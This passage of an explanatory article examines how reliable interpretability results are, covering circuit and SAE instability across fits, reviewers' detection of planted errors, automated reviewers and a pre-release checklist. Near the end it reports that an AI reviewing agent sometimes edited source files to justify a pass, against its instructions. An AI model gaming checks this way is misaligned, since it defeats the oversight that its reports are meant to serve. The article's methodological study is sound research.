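| Pairs that use the same metric | 59% |
| All pairs, comparing only the layers named | 57% |
| Pairs with the same number of edges, comparing only the layers named | 27% |
| Pairs with the same number of edges, from 20 to 2,000 | 46% |

Holding size fixed removes most of the disagreement, but the remaining 27% is still above the limit. That average includes the largest circuits, which can't disagree. Leaving out both extremes of size raises it to 46%, so the claim about layers still fails when the least defensible analyses are dropped. The circuits are nevertheless more consistent than random circuits of matching size, which disagreed on 42% of pairs, compared with 27% for the real ones.

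Mahale's design comes from psychology, where researchers call it a *multiverse analysis*. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes some later versions that give analyses different weights or filter them by how well they predict. A minimum accuracy set in advance would be a sensible filter for circuits.

### Resampled data, rephrased prompts and changed settings

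*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025), an earlier paper by the lead researcher of the dead-salmon study, examined these sources of variation separately. It tested EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), a popular method for finding circuits. The paper passed review at ICML in 2026.

EAP-IG starts with pairs of prompts, an original and an altered version that changes the right answer. To measure an edge's importance exactly, a researcher would run the model on the original prompt, replace that edge's signal with its value from the altered prompt, and see how the output changes. Doing this for every edge takes tens of thousands of runs per prompt. EAP-IG estimates all the effects from a few runs by using the gradient of the output with respect to each signal:

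$$\text{score}(e) = (a'_e - a_e) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{a_e} L(x_k).$$

Here $a_e$ and $a'_e$ are the edge's signals on the original and altered prompts, $L$ is the output measure, and the $x_k$ are $m$ evenly spaced steps between the two inputs. The method averages each edge's score over the dataset and keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

Méloux and colleagues compared circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. These are averages over three small language models and up to three tasks:

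| What changed between fits | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample of the same dataset | 0.56 |
| Newly generated dataset | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

Individual results vary widely around the averages. Under bootstrap resampling, the circuit found in GPT-2 small for subject–verb agreement was the same every time (1.00), while Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct averaged 0.33 on a task that involves predicting a later year.

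Oddly, resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than generating new datasets did. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect objects, the circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 66% of inputs with bootstrap resampling but on only 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone shouldn't cause such a gap, so the experiments probably differed in something else, such as the size of the dataset or the circuit. The table therefore isn't good evidence that paraphrasing matters less than resampling.

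A single differing edge also lowers the overlap index a lot when circuits are small. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of 5/7, or 0.71. Many of the Llama circuits were about that small.

Changing the settings had larger effects. On the later-year task, Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. The least similar circuit had an overlap of 0.09. Six of the seven circuits, including this one, disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of inputs, so error rate was no basis for choosing among them. On the indirect-object task, the lowest overlap was 0.07, but all seven circuits were poor explanations because they disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs.

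Only 464 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 circuits that the methods found for the later-year task, and seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A claim about those seven edges is much safer than a claim about any single circuit.

### Features that depend on the starting values

SAE training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed that sets those weights and gave each SAE the same data in the same order. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one, once by input weights and once by output weights. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

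By that rule, two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42% of them. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), had compared two seeds and reported that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed. Paulo and Belrose suggest that earlier work found more agreement because it used smaller SAEs with a different activation function. In their tests, the overlap between seeds fell as they added features and rose with longer training.

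Many of the unshared features had good written explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. A readable explanation isn't enough to show that a feature is real, because SAEs trained on random networks also produce features with readable explanations.

A feature can also disappear while the information it carried remains. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets span the same space, but the two SAEs share no features by the 0.7 rule, because no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other.

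Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that some features change between SAEs, using 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time under a looser matching rule that compares only output weights. Most features recurred in nearly every SAE, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. Together, these unstable features spanned much the same space in each SAE, and removing them hurt reconstruction far less than removing stable ones did. A team can therefore put more trust in features that recur, but shouldn't present one SAE's features as a complete list of the model's concepts.

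### What more data can fix

A result may change between fits because of sampling noise, because the analyst chose different settings, or because several explanations work equally well. Only sampling noise reliably shrinks as the dataset grows.

Suppose the last place in a circuit goes to whichever of two edges has the higher measured average score, and their true averages are 0.50 and 0.45. Each score varies independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. With $n$ prompts, the difference between the measured averages has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2/n}$. The weaker edge is chosen about 24% of the time with 100 prompts and about 1% with 1,000.

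Changing the settings changes the true averages. If another ablation method makes them 0.45 and 0.50, a larger dataset will only make two analysts using different methods more certain of different edges. If the model has two parallel routes to the answer and either is enough, a search for a small circuit may return either one, however many prompts it uses.

Experiments support this account of sampling noise. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits in image models became steadily more stable as the dataset grew. *Certified Circuits* (2026) combines results from many random subsamples of the data. Over 40 runs with different seeds, its circuits for 100 image classes had an average overlap of 0.97. Combining subsamples removes most of the randomness in the procedure, but the circuits could still depend on its settings.

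Sampling noise had little effect on the flip rate in Mahale's study. Comparing only analyses with the same seed, and so the same sample of prompts, lowered the rate from 0.732 to 0.731. A larger sample would therefore have done little to reconcile the early-layer and late-layer conclusions.

Real differences between prompts can look like noise. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompt's template, with almost no overlap between groups. Averaging over more templates would blend the two circuits into one that may match neither, so it is better to report a circuit for each template.

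### Different circuits that do the same job

Low overlap might be harmless if the circuits compute the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, using words from four frequency bands and a mixed control. Average overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 depending on the model. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which made it look as if the models handled rare and common words differently.

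Further tests suggested otherwise. Edges that appeared only in one band's circuits improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a positive control, the team trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. The tests could have missed very small differences between bands, or differences at particular word positions.

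Whether two circuits count as equally faithful also depends on how a team scores them. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections, so two poor circuits can both score well.

Mahale's circuits don't appear to be interchangeable in this way. Mahale used Cohen's kappa to measure whether pairs of circuits were right on the same examples. Kappa is 0 when two circuits agree only as often as expected by chance given their accuracies, and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.015 overall and below 0.05 at every circuit size. Kappa is only meaningful if both circuits are tested on the same prompts, and the seed in this study changes the prompts. Repeating the measurement on one fixed test set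 would make the result more convincing.

Where circuits really are interchangeable, a team can still claim that a particular circuit is sufficient for a task on the tested inputs. They can also make claims about what the circuits have in common, such as shared edges or the rule they carry out. They can't claim to have found *the* circuit, or that the behaviour happens in the late layers if an equally good circuit lies mostly in the early ones. A difference between the circuits found for two tasks is also weak evidence that the tasks use different mechanisms. This matters in practice because someone who disables one circuit to stop a behaviour may leave another that can still produce it.

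### Reporting how many fits agree

A team can fit its result many times and report the share of fits that support the sentence in its abstract. In Mahale's data, the sentence "GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object mainly in its late layers" has the support of 44% of the analyses that reached a conclusion, and of 21% of all 15,840. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before fitting, write the sentence and a fixed rule for deciding whether a fit supports it.
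2. List the settings that a competent critic might choose, with a reason for each, and set a minimum standard of accuracy.
3. For each setting, refit with several seeds and on bootstrap resamples of the data.
4. Report the share of supporting fits for each setting as well as overall, and count the fits that failed the standard.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) automates part of this by pruning one network of connections under many threshold settings and recording how often each edge survives. This added 0.19 seconds to a run on short factual prompts. The settings need to differ in kind, because if each is only stricter than the last, the edges that survive all of them are the same ones that survive the strictest. This happened on all 50 prompts when Parekh tried it with one model.

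Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. The share of fits that support the paper's claim is more useful to readers, because circuits can differ in many edges and still support the same claim. This share is not the probability that the claim is true, because it depends on which settings are chosen, and they might all have the same fault.

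The breakdown by setting can show where a problem comes from. Suppose two teams each try five settings with 20 refits per setting:

| Setting | Team 1: fits that support the claim | Team 2: fits that support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 16 |
| B | 19 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 16 |
| D | 19 | 15 |
| E | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 78 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

Team 1's claim fails completely under setting E, and more data is unlikely to help. Unless the team has a good reason to reject that setting, it should limit the claim to the other four. Team 2's failures are spread evenly across the settings, so it should try a larger dataset. If its success rate rises towards 100%, the failures were mostly sampling noise. If the rate stays near 78%, there may be more than one adequate explanation, and the abstract should describe only what those explanations have in common.

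## Which checks catch these errors before release

A submitted paper usually reports a single fit, so only its authors can count how many fits support the abstract. How many other checks they can leave to reviewers depends on how many errors reviewers catch, which researchers measure by planting known errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers report.

### How many planted errors human reviewers find

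Much of the evidence on human reviewers comes from medicine. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) gave the same three test papers to 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

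If three reviewers each found 29% of the errors independently, together they would find 64% ($1 - 0.71^3$). The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same errors. In all three papers, the error they found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

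Training reviewers seems to help only a little. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reviews ten trials, including one that counted the errors reviewers found. On average, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Cochrane rates this evidence as low-certainty. The trial may be the BMJ experiment, so the two results may not be independent.

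Specific questions may help more. Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist made little or no difference to how completely papers reported their methods. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* tested an online tool that takes reviewers through the reporting items. Using it, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial judged an average of 6.39 of nine items correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual review. This is evidence that novices can spot missing information when they know what to look for, but not that they can spot a faulty analysis.

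### Errors in accepted papers, and what automated reviewers find

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-5 to search 2,500 published machine learning papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR for objective mistakes that had survived review, such as wrong formulas and tables that contradict the text. The model flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

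The team checked 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263 (83%). They judged 86 of these substantive, meaning they could change a result or its interpretation. That share doesn't apply to published papers in general, because the team sampled only papers in which GPT-5 had flagged a substantive mistake. When they planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, the checker found 60%, so it probably missed many real ones too.

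These figures don't give the reviewers' detection rate, because reviewers may have found other mistakes that the authors fixed before publication. They are also weak evidence about the kind of error in the seven cases, because Bianchi and colleagues told the checker to ignore experimental design, and over half of what it flagged was mathematics. In a typical example, a paper gives 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table.

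Automated reviewers vary widely in how many planted errors they find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 180 errors in 15 machine learning preprints and 177 in 15 astrophysics preprints. GPT-5.5 with long instructions found 81.1% of the machine learning errors, while two small models trained for reviewing found 1.7% and 2.8%. Most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

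Detection rates were much lower in other tests. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems on 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of them. Some of the missed errors appeared in the system's working log but not in its final review. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two open models found 12.1% of planted errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify the paper. With the ordinary request, neither model found any of the trends that the researchers had reversed.

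Omissions are especially hard to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some of them by deleting text. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that it reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. An interpretability paper that doesn't report its search over layers has the same kind of gap.

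The high scores also come with many comments to sort through. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the unmatched ones were right.

### Running the code as well as reading the report

Most of the planted errors contradict something else in the paper or in a source it cites, but faults in code or data may not. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a reviewer for interpretability research that also runs the code. It is based on Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic.

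The team evaluated 30 research outputs. Ten were code repositories from human research projects, and AI agents produced the other 20. Ten of the AI outputs repeated known results, such as the circuit for indirect objects, and ten explored open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The results therefore apply at least as much to AI-generated research as to conference submissions.

MechEvalAgent answers yes-or-no questions about three properties:

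- *Coherence* covers whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code follows the plan and whether the report gives measures of uncertainty.
- *Reproducibility* covers whether the code runs correctly and whether a new session can repeat the experiment without seeing the report. The repeated numbers must fall within 5% of the originals.
- *Generalisability* covers whether the finding holds on a new model or new data. The agent has up to three attempts, and one successful example is enough to pass.

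One project reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that predicts acronyms, but the rerun gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. The human expert found no problem with that project. In another project, an expert objected that the AI agent doing the research had switched models without a reason, but the code switched only when the first model failed to load.

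Three of the paper's authors served as the human experts, one per project. They answered the same questions as MechEvalAgent and agreed with it more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when MechEvalAgent could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. That drop exaggerates the value of running code, because the restricted versions still had to answer questions such as whether the code ran, and they often answered "fail" without evidence. A human reviewer could say that the paper doesn't provide the answer.

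MechEvalAgent alone found 22.6% of the coherence issues, 55.3% of the reproducibility issues and 57.1% of the generalisability issues. Overall, 67 issues were found by both MechEvalAgent and the experts, 51 by MechEvalAgent alone and 20 by the experts alone. In one of those 20, the report presented a neuron's effect as general, although the result came from a single translation task.

If each issue in these counts is one failed question, MechEvalAgent and the experts disagreed on 51 + 20 = 71 questions. A reviewer that answered "pass" to every question, a baseline the paper doesn't report, would have disagreed with the experts on 87, the number the experts marked as failed. The high agreement rate therefore mostly reflects how many questions have "pass" as the answer, and the list of issues is better evidence of MechEvalAgent's value.

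The figure of 51 is also uncertain. MechEvalAgent ran three times, and a question counted as failed if any run failed it, whereas the experts reviewed only once. MechEvalAgent also failed projects for copying blocks of code, which the experts often accepted. The appendix gives an average of 4.57 issues per project that only MechEvalAgent found, or about 137 in total rather than 51. By the same averages, only about five of them concern generalisability.

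Repeating an experiment also doesn't reveal a fault in its design. A rerun of Kirin's first test would have given 95.2% again. MechEvalAgent checks whether authors justify their main design choices, and it flagged one project's thresholds as arbitrary. But it has no specific check for whether related rows appear on both sides of the data split or whether the baseline had equal tuning, so authors need to check both themselves.

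### Eleven steps before release

The resource estimates below are rough and apply to the invented refusal study, with 1,000 requests and saved activations. A "T" marks a step a reviewer can do from the text alone.

1. **Write the claim as one sentence (T).** Name the model, the layer and the inputs, as in "A linear probe at layer 20 separates refused from answered English requests about weapons and cooking." This takes minutes. It would have limited the first reading of neuron 221 to Quora questions. A reviewer can write the same sentence from the abstract and look for an experiment behind each part. Reblitz-Richardson also keeps a ledger in which every number in a draft must have an entry. Withdrawn claims stay there beside their replacements, so that nobody puts them back by accident.

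2. **State the expected number if the claim is true and if it is false (T).** The arithmetic takes about an hour. It would have exposed Kirin's 95.2%, since annotators disagreed on 25–30% of the pairs. When arithmetic can't supply the number for a false claim, networks with random weights can. Twenty of them need 20 more passes over the requests, perhaps an hour or two of computing. That run, which a reviewer can't do from the text, would have caught the sentiment probes that did no better on BERT than on random networks.

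3. **Run a positive control.** This usually costs one more run of an experiment that already exists. For an ablation, show that the old probe no longer works and that the method does harm the model in a case where it must. Jiang's single ablation would have failed this test at the last layer, where the model needs parity to answer. Random directions of equal size make a useful companion test. Reblitz-Richardson had reported that pushing Llama 3.1 8B along a harmfulness direction reversed 23% of its replies. In a later test with matched controls, that direction reversed none, while some random directions reversed more than 60%.

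4. **Split the data by the right unit.** Keep everything that shares a source on the same side, such as both replies to one prompt or all rewordings of one request. Then count the sources that appear on both sides and the pairs with identical inputs. This takes a few lines of code and a refit. It would have caught the leak in Kirin's linear probes, and the count of identical inputs would have caught the cut-off replies in the correction.

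5. **Fix thresholds on separate data.** The same goes for the layer, the sign and the rule for choosing a winner. The cost is data, perhaps 200 of the 1,000 requests. This step would have changed the result of the first SAE probing post, which picked the better method for each dataset by its test score.

6. **Tune the baseline equally.** Record how many settings each method had, and give the baseline any trick that helped the new method. For probes this may take an afternoon, but in general it costs about as much as tuning the method itself. The later SAE probing results needed this step, since three apparent advantages shrank or disappeared once the baselines improved.

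7. **Vary the inputs (T, in part).** Add inputs that separate the claimed property from whatever coincides with it. Writing and labelling a few hundred requests takes a day or two. This would have caught the truth probe that followed Alice's opinion. A reviewer can't run the new inputs but can list from the text what never varied.

8. **Normalise scale.** Before comparing layers or models, divide the noise or the intervention by the typical size of the activations. The extra code takes minutes, and the rerun takes as long as the original experiment. This step would have removed most of the difference between layers in Reblitz-Richardson's fragility study.

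9. **Refit.** A hundred refits of a probe take minutes, while a second SAE costs as much to train as the first. Refitting after an ablation would have caught Jiang's surviving copies of the information. Refitting with other seeds and settings would have shown that circuits for one behaviour can support opposite conclusions.

10. **Have someone uninvolved try to refute the claim.** Allow a day of a colleague's time. Hand over the sentence from step 1, the data and the code, and ask for a case in which the claim fails. A request for general comments is likely to find less, judging by the results for automated reviewers told to verify. Reblitz-Richardson calls the reading that caught the scale error "fresh-context", which suggests a new session of the AI agent that helped with the work. That would make the step much cheaper.

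11. **Rerun everything from the released code.** The experts in Bai and colleagues' study took an average of 2.2 hours per project, and 3.35 hours for human-written ones. A rerun alone would have caught none of the seven cases with certainty, because faulty code gives the same faulty number again. Someone reading Jiang's code along the way might have noticed that the probe and the ablation used different tensors.

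The numbers from step 2 also show whether the sample is large enough. For an effect averaged over $n$ pairs with standard deviation $s$, the smallest effect that an experiment would detect about 80% of the time is roughly

$$\frac{2.8\,s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the differences between pairs have a standard deviation of $s = 0.3$, the smallest effect that a two-sided test at the 5% level can detect with 80% power is 0.175 with 23 pairs and 0.084 with 100 pairs. A team that expects an effect of 0.1 would learn little from 23 pairs, and shouldn't report a non-significant result from them as evidence of no effect. Reblitz-Richardson registered a power calculation of this kind before adding 19 request pairs to an experiment, and correctly predicted from it that one secondary comparison would stay unresolved.

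For the unmarked steps, a reviewer can tell from the text only whether the authors report the check. That is still useful, because a reviewer with this list can ask for the splitting unit or the number of baseline settings in one sentence, and the authors can answer in their reply.

The numbers in the last column of this table refer to the steps above:

| Case | Review passed | Defect | Warning sign | Check |
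|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE probes that beat baselines | Authors' own, for a forum post | Winner chosen on test scores, weak baselines | No rule for when to use the method | 5, 6 |
| Sentiment probes and readable SAE features | Varied, with no single original paper | No comparison with random networks | Single words reveal the property | 2 |
| Preference probe | Author's own, for a preprint | Fixed order, pairs on both sides of the split | One score too high, another far below chance | 2, 4 |
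| Truth probe and neuron 221 | ICLR for the probe; the neuron's first reading was unpublished | Too few kinds of input | A simpler method did almost as well as the truth probe | 1, 7 |
| Fragility across layers | Author's own, for a preprint | Noise not scaled to the activations | Late layers at the measure's cap, a control listed as not run | 8, 10 |
| Ablated directions | None known beyond the author's own | Information left in the layer, wrong tensor | No damage at a layer that the answer depends on | 3, 9 |
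| Circuits and SAE features | Varied, with options taken from published code | One fit presented as the only explanation | One seed and one setting | 9 |

### Faults that pre-registration leaves in place

Pre-registering a study means recording its hypothesis and analysis, with a date, before seeing the results. This enforces steps 1, 2 and 5, because a threshold or a rule for picking a winner is then hard to change without readers noticing. Readers can only notice if the record is public, which Shire and Kim's was not.

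A registered plan can also contain the error. Kirin could have registered the test with the preferred reply always first, and version 1 recommended a fixed order to others. Mahale registered a limit for the flip rate before the main run, but the design still gave a vote to circuits that did little better than guessing. Registration shows that the authors didn't choose the analysis to suit the result, but it doesn't show that the analysis measures the right thing.

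Registered plans also change. Reblitz-Richardson lists 16 entries in the amendment record for the refusal research. One conclusion rested on 11 request pairs, changed when the sample grew to 23, and changed again after a test with subspaces of different sizes. Publishing the amendments is much better than hiding them, since readers can see which claims came from the original plan. But after that many changes, registration gives the final conclusions only part of its usual protection.

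Interpretability researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they find it, which is a good reason not to register the exploration. They can still register a test of what they find. A team can explore half of its data freely, register a one-sentence claim and one test, and then open the other half. This takes an hour of writing and reduces statistical power somewhat.

### Where automated review falls short

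Automated review is cheap enough for every author to use. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per paper in Litvak's test. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but pooling the results of different models raised the total considerably, so a second review should use a different model.

More computing may not fix an agent's lenience. In early runs, Bai and colleagues' agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The team then restricted its access to files but found that it still tended to pass projects when a question was ambiguous.

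Newer systems try to change the experiment as well as repeat it. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates interpretability hypotheses, runs the experiments and then tests whether supported conclusions hold with other methods, datasets or models. That comes close to steps 7 and 9. The paper measures how reliably the system runs experiments by having it reproduce 16 papers, but this doesn't show how many false findings the verification stage would stop. In the case studies, the same model runs the experiments and the verification, so the two stages may miss the same errors. However, a different model gives an independent review when the system revises its work.

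A more direct test would put the defects from the seven cases into working interpretability projects and count how many each reviewer finds. It should also include sound projects, because otherwise a reviewer that flags every split as leaky would get a perfect score.

### Publishing refutations

Step 10 needs someone willing to spend a day checking another team's claim. Inside a research group, people do this as a favour to a colleague. After release, a critic needs some other reason to do it, and a failed control is hard to publish. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues propose that machine learning conferences open a track for refutations and critiques, where critics could publish such work.

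The track would probably attract mostly attacks on famous papers, since those bring the most attention, but errors in famous papers also mislead the most readers. Researchers would still need other ways to correct obscure papers, such as PubPeer, a website where they can comment on published work.

A more serious worry is that refutations can be wrong too. A critic who reports that an effect disappeared may have broken the experiment, so they need a positive control as much as the original authors did. The critique of unsupervised truth probes was largely convincing, but it supported one point with accuracy measured on training data. A track for critiques would have to review them at least as strictly as other papers and publish each one with a reply from the original authors.

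The track could also lead authors who fear a public refutation to release less code and data, since both make a result easier to refute. Accepting authors' corrections of their own work would reduce that risk. Kantamneni, Engels, Kirin and Reblitz-Richardson all published corrections without such a track, but authors get little credit for a note on a forum post or a new version of a preprint.

Conferences are also short of reviewers. ICLR submissions rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026, according to figures that Bianchi and colleagues cite. A short fixed format would keep the extra work small. It would include the original claim in one sentence, a script that first reproduces the published number, and the single change that makes the result fail. A reviewer could check many submissions in this format in an afternoon, at least for experiments as small as a probe.
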